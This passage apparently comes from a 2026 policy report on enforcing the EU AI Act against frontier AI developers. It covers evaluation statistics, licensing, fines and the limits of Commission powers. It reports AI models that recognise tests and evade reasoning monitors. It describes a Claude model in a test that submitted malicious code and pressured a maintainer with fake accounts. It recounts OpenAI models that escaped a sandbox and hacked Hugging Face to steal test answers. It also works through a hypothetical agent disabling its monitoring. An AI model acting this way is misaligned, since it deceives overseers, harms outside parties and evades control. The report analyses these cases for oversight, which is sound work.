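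Recruitment is slow, and adding posts would not fix the causes. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that the Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies could easily earn more than $1 million. The Office can hire only EU citizens, and the process takes months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the European Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until August 2026. A European Commission (2026) call for contract staff, with a September deadline, offered one-year contracts that the Commission could extend to a total of six years.

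According to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, the Commission plans to get outside help from the Scientific Panel and a pool of specialised AI safety firms. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with separate contracts for different risks, including loss of control. That is a modest sum in a field where, as Transformer reported, some individual researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Transformer also put the whole Office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with.

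The safety unit also has to read the frameworks, model reports and incident notices of perhaps 5 to 15 companies. With outside help, it could probably run one deep evaluation at a time. It could not routinely test every new frontier model, and the Act does not require it to.

### What a result proves

A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence, because the model has just demonstrated it. A test that finds nothing is much weaker. Suppose testers give an agent *n* separate tasks and it never tries to escape. If the true chance of an attempt is *p* per task, the chance of seeing none at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

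(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 test runs without an escape attempt, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as one in a thousand. If customers start a million such tasks a day, up to a thousand of those could involve an escape attempt. The testers would need about three million clean runs to lower the upper limit to one in a million.

Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere, which evidence from 2026 makes doubtful. In November, OpenAI reported in the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute met the same problem when it replayed a scenario in which an earlier Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated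 more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether they were better behaved or only better at spotting the test.

More tests of the same kind would not help, because a model's behaviour in three million runs that it recognises as tests is little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. Deeper access might help, because testers who can change the system's state can remove the clues that reveal a test, and those who have the weights can try to suppress the model's recognition of tests. This is perhaps the best argument for the wide access in Regulation 2026/1755, since testers confined to an API can do little more than write more convincing scenarios.

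Results also go out of date. A company may update its model several times while an evaluation is under way, or connect it to a new tool that gives it abilities the testers never saw. The Office's finding, though reliable, would then apply to a version that few people still use.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a pass. Martino Lena argues that safety claims depend on choices about what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that companies don't have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. Her criticism also applies to the Office's own tests. If its experts found that a model copied itself in two runs out of a thousand, they would have a much better estimate than the company's, but they would still need a reason to call that rate acceptable or unacceptable.

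### When a test causes harm

Testers want realistic conditions so that they can learn how a model is likely to behave in use, but such conditions can put outsiders at risk. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that it had run in July, with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

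OpenAI's testers had a worse outcome the same month, when two of the company's models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, the models did it to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. If they had got the answers unnoticed, the testers would have recorded a high score that didn't reflect the models' ability.

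An Article 92 evaluation could go wrong in the same way, particularly if the testers use a version without filters and have the company's logging switched off. The evaluation chapter of the European Commission's regulation has detailed rules on protecting confidential information, but none on containing the model during a test or on who pays if it damages someone else's systems. The Commission can set conditions in each access decision, so it could require an isolated network and a separate team to monitor the test. A simulated internet would protect outsiders better than a live one, but it might also make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

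## Should frontier AI need a licence before training or release?

The EU AI Act does not require a licence for a frontier model. The provider notifies the Commission, assesses the model's risks itself, and may release the model once it considers those risks acceptable. Article 52, as amended, sets out the notification procedure and contains no approval step. Adding one would require a new EU law.

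### How close the present duties come to approval

Some duties do apply before release. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a model's life begins with its main training run, and the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. The provider must also test the model before first putting it on the market, though its own staff may do the testing (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded*, 2024).

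The European Commission's Code of Practice adds a release decision but leaves it to the company, which writes and applies the criteria. A signatory promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for anything its tests may have missed. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. It must also tell the AI Office whether governments have any influence on the decision, and it may report that they have none.

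The timetable gives the Office little chance to object. A signatory must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before release and then has five business days to hand it over, so the Office may have only a week to read a newcomer's framework. The full model report can arrive up to three weeks after release, and until then the Office has little more than the company's reasons for releasing the model.

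The company already carries the burden of proof in one case, when its model is above the compute threshold and it wants the model taken out of the systemic-risk class. It must then show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission's guidelines don't let it cite safeguards as an argument, and the extra duties continue while the Commission decides. A licence would put the same burden on the company when it wants to release the model.

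### What a licence could attach to

A regulator could license the developer, as financial regulators license banks. It would check how well the company protects its models from theft, who can stop a launch, and whether staff can report concerns. This approach requires the least work from the regulator, because it reviews each company only once every few years, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

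Regulators could also require a licence for each training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this to the approval that rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already need. The company would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with the abilities it expects the model to have, its security measures and its testing plans. Because the model would not exist yet, the regulator would have to rely on the company's forecast. It could compensate by requiring the company to pause training and test the model at set points.

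Licensing the data centre would help catch developers that never apply. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late solution may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that cannot take part in a very large run without a valid digital licence. The licence would expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke it by not renewing it.

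At release, the regulator would have a finished model to examine. The regulator could study the company's test results, run its own tests, and demand more safeguards before granting a licence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats access through an API and publication of the weights as separate approval steps. This makes sense because a company can switch off an API but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

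Finally, a licence could cover internal use. The regulator would check what the model can access inside the company, such as the internet, its own monitoring software, or the code for its successor. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point out that companies use models internally before wide release and may never sell some of them. This licence is the most relevant to loss of control, since an agent can escape before the company releases it. It is also the hardest for the EU to impose, because most internal use takes place in California and the model may not be on the European market.

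### How the EU approves medicines and aircraft

The EU already runs strict approval regimes for medicines and aircraft. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A committee of experts from national agencies assesses the application, and the Commission takes the final decision. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and must also approve the organisation that designs a large aircraft.

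| | Medicines | Large aircraft | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The Commission, on the EMA's advice | EASA | The provider |
| Burden of proof | The company must show quality, safety and efficacy | The manufacturer must show that the design meets each requirement | The provider must justify its decision, but needs nobody's agreement |
| Time for approval | Up to 210 days of assessment, plus pauses and the Commission's decision | Five years, which EASA can extend | None |
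| Main evidence | Trials in patients | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests | The provider's tests, sometimes with outside evaluators |

Drug companies design, run and pay for the trials of their own medicines, and the EMA examines the data and can have inspectors visit the sites. An AI licensing body could work the same way, which would suit an office with about 40 people working on frontier models. But the EMA has roughly 900 staff and draws on thousands of experts in the national agencies.

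Drug trials also suit AI because they can show that a treatment works even when nobody fully understands how. Unlike drugs, though, some AI models can apparently recognise when they are being tested. AI companies also update their models all the time, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval and its maker needs permission for significant changes.

Aviation uses a different kind of evidence. EASA's guidance allows a failure that would destroy the aircraft about once in a billion flight hours. To establish that by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers calculate the rate from the parts instead. If two independent control systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

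10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or once in ten billion hours

The calculation works only if the engineers know how often each part fails and can show that one part's failure doesn't cause another's. Nobody can yet divide a model's weights into parts with known failure rates. A developer can put a filter and a monitor around the model, but it can't safely multiply their failure rates if an agent that learns to evade one could evade the other in the same way.

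Even aviation regulators depend heavily on what the applicant tells them. The American regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and its European counterpart, EASA, largely relied on the American approval. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The knowledge gap between AI companies and their regulator is wider than the gap between Boeing and its regulator was.

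### The case for a licence

Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that a licence can prevent a breach, while fines and orders come after one. They proposed requiring a licence for wide release, and possibly another for development because someone can steal a model before its release. They supported licensing only if there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appeared inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden.

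The first condition looks much closer to being met after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company. It is too early to judge the second, because the EU has been able to enforce its alternative to licensing only since August.

Later papers describe the procedure in more detail. *Certified Safe* (2024) observes that frontier developers all follow much the same steps to build their models, so a regulator could place checkpoints along the way. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* proposes that the company present a safety case before development begins. Regulators would then follow the model through each stage, which should mean fewer surprises after approval.

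Support has also come from inside the industry. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that governments should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The main difference between the two regimes is that, when the evidence is limited, a company may release its model under notification but must wait under a licence. Waiting is the better default if a mistake could be very large and irreversible. It is a poor default for a model that does ordinary office work and that the company can switch off within minutes.

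### No agreed pass mark

AI has no accepted limit on the probability of catastrophic failure comparable to aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. Without one, licensing officials might approve any system that the company's own tests supported, or refuse those that worried them.

Regulators have had to handle new technology without settled standards before. When manufacturers began designing electric air taxis, EASA's existing rules didn't fit, so in 2019 it published special requirements for them. An AI regulator could begin by refusing licences in clear cases, such as when an agent disables its monitoring during tests. It could also compare the risk criteria that companies already write under the Code and ask the company with the loosest criteria to justify the difference.

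This answers only half the objection, because it is easier to agree on what should fail than on what should pass. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the AI Act rests on the tacit assumption that a model's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is a poor fit for agents. A one-off licence would rest on the same assumption. The regulator would have to specify in advance which changes need fresh approval. These might include new tools and much longer running times as well as further training.

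### Delay

The EMA's timetable would be too slow for frontier AI. If a regulator had begun a 210-day assessment of GPT-5.6 when OpenAI previewed it on 26 June 2026, the assessment would have lasted until January 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before that assessment would have finished. Delay also postpones benefits, including tools that defenders need against cyber-attacks. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) warned that American limits on releases could give Chinese developers an advantage.

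Approval can be much faster when the regulator reviews evidence as it arrives. The EMA recommended the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about three weeks after the formal application, because it had been assessing the data since October. An AI regulator that followed a model from the start of training could speed up approval in a similar way.

EU merger control offers another way to limit delay. Companies must notify the Commission of a large merger and may not complete it for 25 working days. If the Commission does nothing in that time, the merger counts as approved. A similar rule for AI would require developers to submit the full model report about five weeks before release, and the Office could extend the wait only for a stated concern. The Office would not need a general standard for approval, but if it were understaffed, many models would be released without it having read their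 reports.

A European release licence would also be weak protection against loss of control. A company without a licence could not offer its model to European customers, but it could still use the model in the United States and sell it elsewhere, leaving Europeans exposed to an agent that escaped. The licence would reduce that risk only if the company delayed its launch everywhere or changed the model to get approval.

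### Incumbents and newcomers

Requiring a licence could strengthen the companies whose power already worries people, because an approval process costs a small company almost as much as a large one. If an application cost €20 million, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a €2 billion training run but 20 per cent to the cost of a €100 million one. Established companies would also have specialist staff and years of contact with the regulator.

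Belfield replies that only 5 to 10 very large companies can afford frontier training runs, so compliance would be a small part of their costs. This argument is convincing only if the licensing threshold rises with the frontier. In 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. A licence requirement fixed at that figure would eventually cover many companies well behind the leaders.

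A high threshold could help newcomers, because the leaders would have to wait for approval while companies below the threshold kept working and narrowed the gap. But a successful newcomer would face the full licensing requirements just as it began to compete with the leaders. The EMA reduces fees for small companies and gives them advice, and an AI regulator could do the same. The price of computing power would probably remain a larger barrier than the licence.

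### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. A company can quickly lose control of the weights even if it restricts access to them. Anderljung and colleagues report that Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that within a week users had posted them on several websites.

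The case for prior approval is strongest for open-weight models, because an order issued after publication can't bring the copies back. For the same reason, a licence would be close to a ban, since no open-weight model could pass if the regulator required continued monitoring and a working off-switch. Banning open-weight models at the frontier would leave businesses and researchers dependent on a few companies' APIs, and so increase the concentration of capability.

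A narrower test would measure how much an open release adds to what people can already download. The Code similarly exempts a model from its anti-theft security commitments if a more capable one is publicly available. The regulator could also let the developer offer the model through an API first and approve the release of the weights some months later, once the developer had seen how people used it. The Code already lists such staged access as a possible safeguard.

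Neither approach solves the problem of foreign releases. A Chinese developer that published its model's weights without applying for a licence would break EU law if it offered them on the European market, but the weights would still spread. European developers would then have to meet a condition that some of their rivals ignored. That is a reason to set a high bar for refusing an open release, but not to give up the power to refuse a model that could do catastrophic damage.

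### Political misuse

The American government gave opponents of licensing a good example in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June said it authorised no mandatory licensing. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interpreted this as a rejection of an AI regulator modelled on drug regulation. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then shut both models down for all users.

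*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the order came after Amazon, which also develops models, warned that its researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the claim. The Pentagon was already in an open dispute with Anthropic. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days, and the commerce secretary said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

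OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a general release on 8 July, 12 days after the preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such a system could let a president favour an ally's company or give one party early access before an election. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government still had not published the framework behind its decisions in mid-October.

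The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects that any drug-style regulator for AI would punish companies that are out of political favour. Rasser draws the opposite conclusion, because Anthropic lost its models when no licensing law existed. He wants a permanent review agency set up by statute, with proportionate remedies and safeguards against capture. The Center for American Progress would add public disclosure and court review.

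Rasser is right that the absence of a formal regime did not protect Anthropic. But a licence would give officials power over every release, and a company can challenge a written order more easily than a failure to answer its application. Fixed deadlines and published reasons would therefore matter as much as the licensing criteria. The EMA publishes its assessments, including those that end in refusal, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. An EU regulator would also face political difficulty, because most applicants would be American and Washington could treat any refusal as a trade barrier.

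### One model under both regimes

Suppose a company trains an agent with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to sell it in Europe. In testing, the agent disables its monitoring in 3 of 1,000 runs. The company adds a safeguard, repeats the test 500 times and sees no further attempt. If the safeguard had done nothing, the chance of this result would still be:

(1 − 0.003)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

The repeat test is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone. The company nevertheless decides that the risk is acceptable.

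| Stage | Under notification | Under a licence at every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company notifies; the Office can ask questions | The regulator can refuse the run or demand better security |
| Before internal use | The company decides | The regulator can confine the agent to an isolated network |
| Before release | The company decides | The regulator can refuse until the evidence improves |
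| After release | The Commission can order the company to restrict or withdraw the model | The regulator can also suspend the licence |

Under notification, the full report may reach the Office three weeks after the agent goes on sale. By the time an expert there notices that the repeat test was small and asks for more data, customers are already using the agent. Under a licence, the regulator could ask for 3,000 runs without a failure before release. A useless safeguard would have about one chance in 8,000 of passing that test. The extra work might take a few days.

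If the agent recognised that it was being tested, however, it might pass all 3,000 runs and reach the market under either regime. The licence would then do some harm, because customers would trust the official approval and might watch the agent less closely. If the agent escaped during internal use, before the company had applied for a release licence, only conditions on training or internal use could have stopped it.

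## What can the regulator do when a developer breaks the rules?

The Commission can fine a provider, order it to change a model, or order it to take the model off the EU market. By early December 2026, it had not announced any such order or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. These powers deter violations only if companies expect the Commission to use them in time, and its record with online platforms suggests that a fine takes about two years.

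### Orders and commitments

The AI Office starts with dialogue, but the Act doesn't require it to use the other measures in a fixed order. The European Commission's *Article 93*, together with Article 101 and Regulation 2026/1755, sets different conditions for each measure.

| Measure | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | No formal grounds |
| Order to meet the basic duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation | The order must be necessary and appropriate |
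| Order to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Binding commitments | An offer from the provider of a systemic-risk model during a structured dialogue |
| Interim measures | Urgency, and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The order must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the company to reply |

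Article 93 uses the word "request" for these orders, but the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply.

This list of powers has a gap for frontier models. The Commission can order providers to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce their risks, report incidents and protect them from theft. If such a provider keeps reporting incidents late, the Commission can't use this power to make it report on time. It can order the provider to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation. Otherwise, it can only fine the provider or restrict the model.

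Article 93 sets no special condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, the harshest measures it lists. EU courts would still expect the Commission to show that no milder measure would have worked. A restriction can be much narrower than a ban. The Commission might tell a provider to switch off an agent's internet access for European customers, or to offer the model only to customers it has vetted.

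Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes back what customers already have. For a model behind an API, the two have much the same effect because the provider can cut off access. Neither measure can bring back published weights or stop internal use outside the EU.

Commitments let both sides avoid a long dispute. The provider offers to reduce a risk, and the Commission makes the offer binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle cases without a finding that they broke the law. He warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them.

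If a developer breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. But Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission may still have to prove the original breach. It would do well to insist on commitments it can check, such as a maximum rate at which the model attempts to escape in a specified test.

### Emergency orders

Suppose an agent on sale in Europe starts copying itself onto customers' servers. Under its Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can order interim measures, including a halt to the model's sale, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

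Interim measures are the fastest tool against loss of control, but their legal basis may be weak. Articles 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act don't mention them. The power appears in an implementing regulation that the Commission adopted to set procedures for evaluations and proceedings. Under the EU treaties, such a regulation can fill in the details of a law but can't add to it. A company that had to pull its best model would probably argue that the Commission had given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that an interim order only does so sooner.

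The order also requires an apparent breach of the law, not just danger. If a provider tested its model carefully, reported everything on time and still lost control of it, the Commission would have to rely on an ordinary restriction under Article 93.

### The company's rights

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can ask for more time.

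The company also gets every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has hired and named in advance can see the unredacted file, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. This protects rivals' secrets but excludes the engineers who built the model, who may be best able to explain a strange test result. The company has no right to see the internal documents of the AI Office or the Scientific Panel.

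These rights concern fines. For other measures, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives providers the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. Under that regulation, authorities must state their reasons and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases they can act first and hear the company afterwards.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. A request for information, a request for access to the model or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court doesn't count. A company may retire a model within months, but it can't avoid a fine just by doing so.

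A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a company that wants to keep selling its model in the meantime has to ask the court for a temporary order. Amazon obtained such an order suspending its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it on the Commission's appeal (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A similar order in an AI case could keep a model on sale for much of its commercial life.

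### How large a fine could be

Under the European Commission's current text of Article 101, the maximum fine for every breach is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lower maximum that Christoph gives comes from Article 99(5), which, according to Steptoe's overview of the penalties, covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk products.

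For a developer with $50 billion of yearly revenue, the highest possible fine is:

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in about $1.3 billion a day, according to Tech Policy Press. If the Commission counts the turnover of the whole group, as Christoph assumes, Alphabet's ceiling is:

0.03 × 365 × $1.3 billion ≈ $14 billion

In both cases the maximum equals about 11 days of revenue. The €15 million alternative sets the maximum only for companies with revenue below €500 million. A start-up with €100 million of revenue could be fined 15 per cent of it, five times the maximum percentage for a large developer.

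Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's revenue favours companies that are growing fast. If a developer's revenue tripled from $17 billion to $50 billion, the maximum would still be based on the $17 billion and come to only about $500 million.

The fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also consider any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice or during a dialogue. This gives providers another reason to sign the Code, although a signatory that ignored its commitments would have a weak case for leniency.

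### Fines and the gain from an early release

Whether the ceiling deters a company depends on what it could gain by breaking the rules. Suppose the $50 billion developer has a new model that will raise its revenue by a fifth, or about $27 million a day. Its safety team wants another 30 days of testing. By releasing the model at once, the company takes in an extra:

30 × $27 million ≈ $0.8 billion

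If it expects the maximum fine, it loses by releasing early only if the chance of that fine is above:

$0.8 billion ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 55%

This overstates the gain, because running the model costs money. If the company keeps 40 per cent of the extra revenue, the break-even chance falls to about 22 per cent. But some customers who come for the early release will stay for years. The company would also pay the fine long after it received the revenue, and the fine would probably be well below the maximum.

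Alphabet would need a much stronger reason to take the same risk. An early release worth $0.8 billion would be a small fraction of its $14 billion maximum fine, which is based on revenue that includes advertising. The fines therefore deter a conglomerate far more than a specialist AI company, even if their models are equally dangerous.

Withdrawal from the EU market could cost a specialist developer more than a fine. If a quarter of its revenue came from the EU, it would immediately start losing about $34 million a day, and after six weeks the loss would approach the highest possible fine.

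A provider that defied the order might still face only a fine. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but it doesn't expressly give the Commission the power to impose one. If the Commission can't charge the provider for each day of delay, it may have to bring a new case to impose another fine.

### The platform precedent

The Commission has already enforced another technology law against companies of this size. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Those duties began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine in December 2025. If the AI Office moved at the same pace from August 2026, it would issue its first fine in December 2028.

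The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) was €120 million against X, Elon Musk's social media platform, for three breaches, including a misleading blue checkmark for certified accounts (Bellissens, 2026). The next large case was against Temu, an online marketplace. An independent testing organisation bought products from the site for the regulators, and the Commission used the results as evidence that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal goods (PPC Land, 2026). AliExpress then received the largest DSA fine so far for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026).

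| Case | Opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, reporting of illegal content | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 months |
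| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months, without a decision |

Settling cases was no quicker than imposing fines. The second Meta case shows how long a dispute about risk assessment can last. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises four successive annual reports in which the risk of scams stayed largely unchanged. Frontier developers also write their own risk assessments, but few of their models would still be leading products after a 31-month dispute.

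The minimum waiting periods for AI cases add up to only weeks, so investigation and drafting would probably take most of any two-year case. The AI Office could save time because signatories of the Code have already handed over frameworks and model reports. But it may need longer to prove that a model is dangerous than the investigators in the Temu case needed to buy and test products. It also has a much smaller staff for frontier models than the DSA team had for platforms.

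The DSA cases changed what companies do. In the reporting case, Meta has four months to carry out its promises, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. One promise is to let Facebook and Instagram users reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks. This used to take 11 to 20 clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). TikTok agreed to show the full content of each advertisement, including web links, in its public archive, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

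Besides paying its fine, Temu had to submit a plan for repairing its risk assessment by 28 August, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). An advisory board then had a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission had another month to decide. By late October, five months after the fine and two years after the case opened, the Commission had backed the plan, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

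These changes were fairly easy to specify and check. For example, anyone can count the clicks needed to report a post. A commitment on loss of control would be harder to check because nobody can count the situations in which an agent might escape. It would need an agreed test and independent evaluators with the access to repeat it.

The size of the fines is less encouraging. AliExpress paid €550 million, about $640 million. That is less than five days of revenue for the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, and the gain from releasing its new model 24 days early would cover it. Tech Policy Press argues that fines alone have seldom changed technology companies' business practices, and that the Commission's demands for specific design changes matter more. This applies at least as much to AI, since a fine does not stop a dangerous model from running.

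The DSA gives the Commission a second way to act against OpenAI. Peers notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Fines under the DSA can reach 6 per cent of turnover, twice the AI Act's ceiling, and the law expressly allows daily penalties. A ban is harder to obtain because it essentially requires a refusal to remove illegal content and a court's involvement. The DSA covers the service OpenAI offers to the public, so it would be little use against an agent that escaped from an internal test.

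### Tariffs

The US government treats European fines on American companies as a trade matter. In July 2026, the European Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. President Trump responded by threatening "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported.

A tariff can easily cost more than the largest AI fine brings in. The EU sells more than €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so an extra one-percentage-point tariff would cost at least €5 billion if trade stayed the same. Importers and exporters, including carmakers and wine producers with no connection to the dispute, would share that cost. The Commission would have to justify it to them, even if the violation was a late incident report.

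American pressure has not stopped enforcement so far. The Commission fined X in December 2025 despite the risk, noted by Fortune (2025), of renewing tensions with Washington over free speech, and it fined Google seven months later. But Temu and AliExpress, both Chinese companies, account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines listed above. Three fines are too few to tell whether the Commission was more cautious with an American company or found worse breaches at the two marketplaces. Either way, it can't build an enforcement record on frontier AI while avoiding American companies.

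### A political body

The AI Office can investigate and recommend, but only the Commission can enforce the rules, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European AI, so its leaders could delay a sound case because it came at a bad moment in talks with Washington. Outsiders would struggle to prove this, since the Commission doesn't have to explain why it hasn't opened a case.

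An independent agency would have less reason to drop a case in exchange for concessions elsewhere, but it would also have less influence in a dispute with the American government and might hesitate to provoke one without the Commission's support. The Google fine suggests that a political institution can act against a powerful company when it is confident in its case. A published timetable for each investigation would make political delay easier to spot without moving the Office out of the Commission.

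### Dependence on the product

The Commission's threat to withdraw a model from the market is less credible if the EU can't do without it. A company that has built its customer service or accounting software on one model might need months to move to another. If the Commission removed the model overnight, European customers would suffer, and many would blame the Commission. The provider would lose some revenue but could keep selling elsewhere.

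Public authorities have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. Officials worried about cyber-attacks need to know what such a model can do, and they couldn't then compel a company to show them. They have had that power since August, but a developer that cooperates is still more useful to them than one that responds only through its lawyers.

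The Commission could limit the disruption by acting in stages. It might first bar new customers, then switch off the dangerous functions, and give existing customers time to change supplier before withdrawing the model completely. This would be a sensible response to a persistent fault, but too slow for a model that was already spreading from server to server.

### The Commission's answer and its critics

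Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American opposition to international regulation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), she argued that regulation can support innovation by building the trust that innovation depends on. But the European Commission's preference for dialogue allows delay, because its guidance sets no limit on how long a dialogue may last before it counts as having failed.

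Critics in Europe want more urgent enforcement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights have both called for strong enforcement. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain went further in their November 2026 open letter. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argue that the risk changed fundamentally during 2026, as models gained dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems attacked European computers. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the call.

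The groups are right about evaluations, because the Commission can't order a provider to reduce a systemic risk until it has carried one out. Each month spent only on asking questions therefore delays that order too. An early evaluation would also strengthen the dialogue, because the Office would have its own results to confront the company with. But the letter would go too far if it meant that every case must end in a fine or a withdrawal, since a provider that fixes a problem quickly should benefit from doing so.

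The heads of government can't order the Commission to open a case against a particular company, but they could give the Office more staff. They could also agree in advance to answer American tariffs together, so that the country whose exports suffered most would not be the first to ask the Commission to drop a case.

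## What did the 2026 loss-of-control incidents show about these powers?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The Commission used its new powers to question both companies, but by early December it had not opened formal proceedings against either. Its authority to do so is in dispute. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still holds once an agent has escaped.

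### The intrusion at Hugging Face

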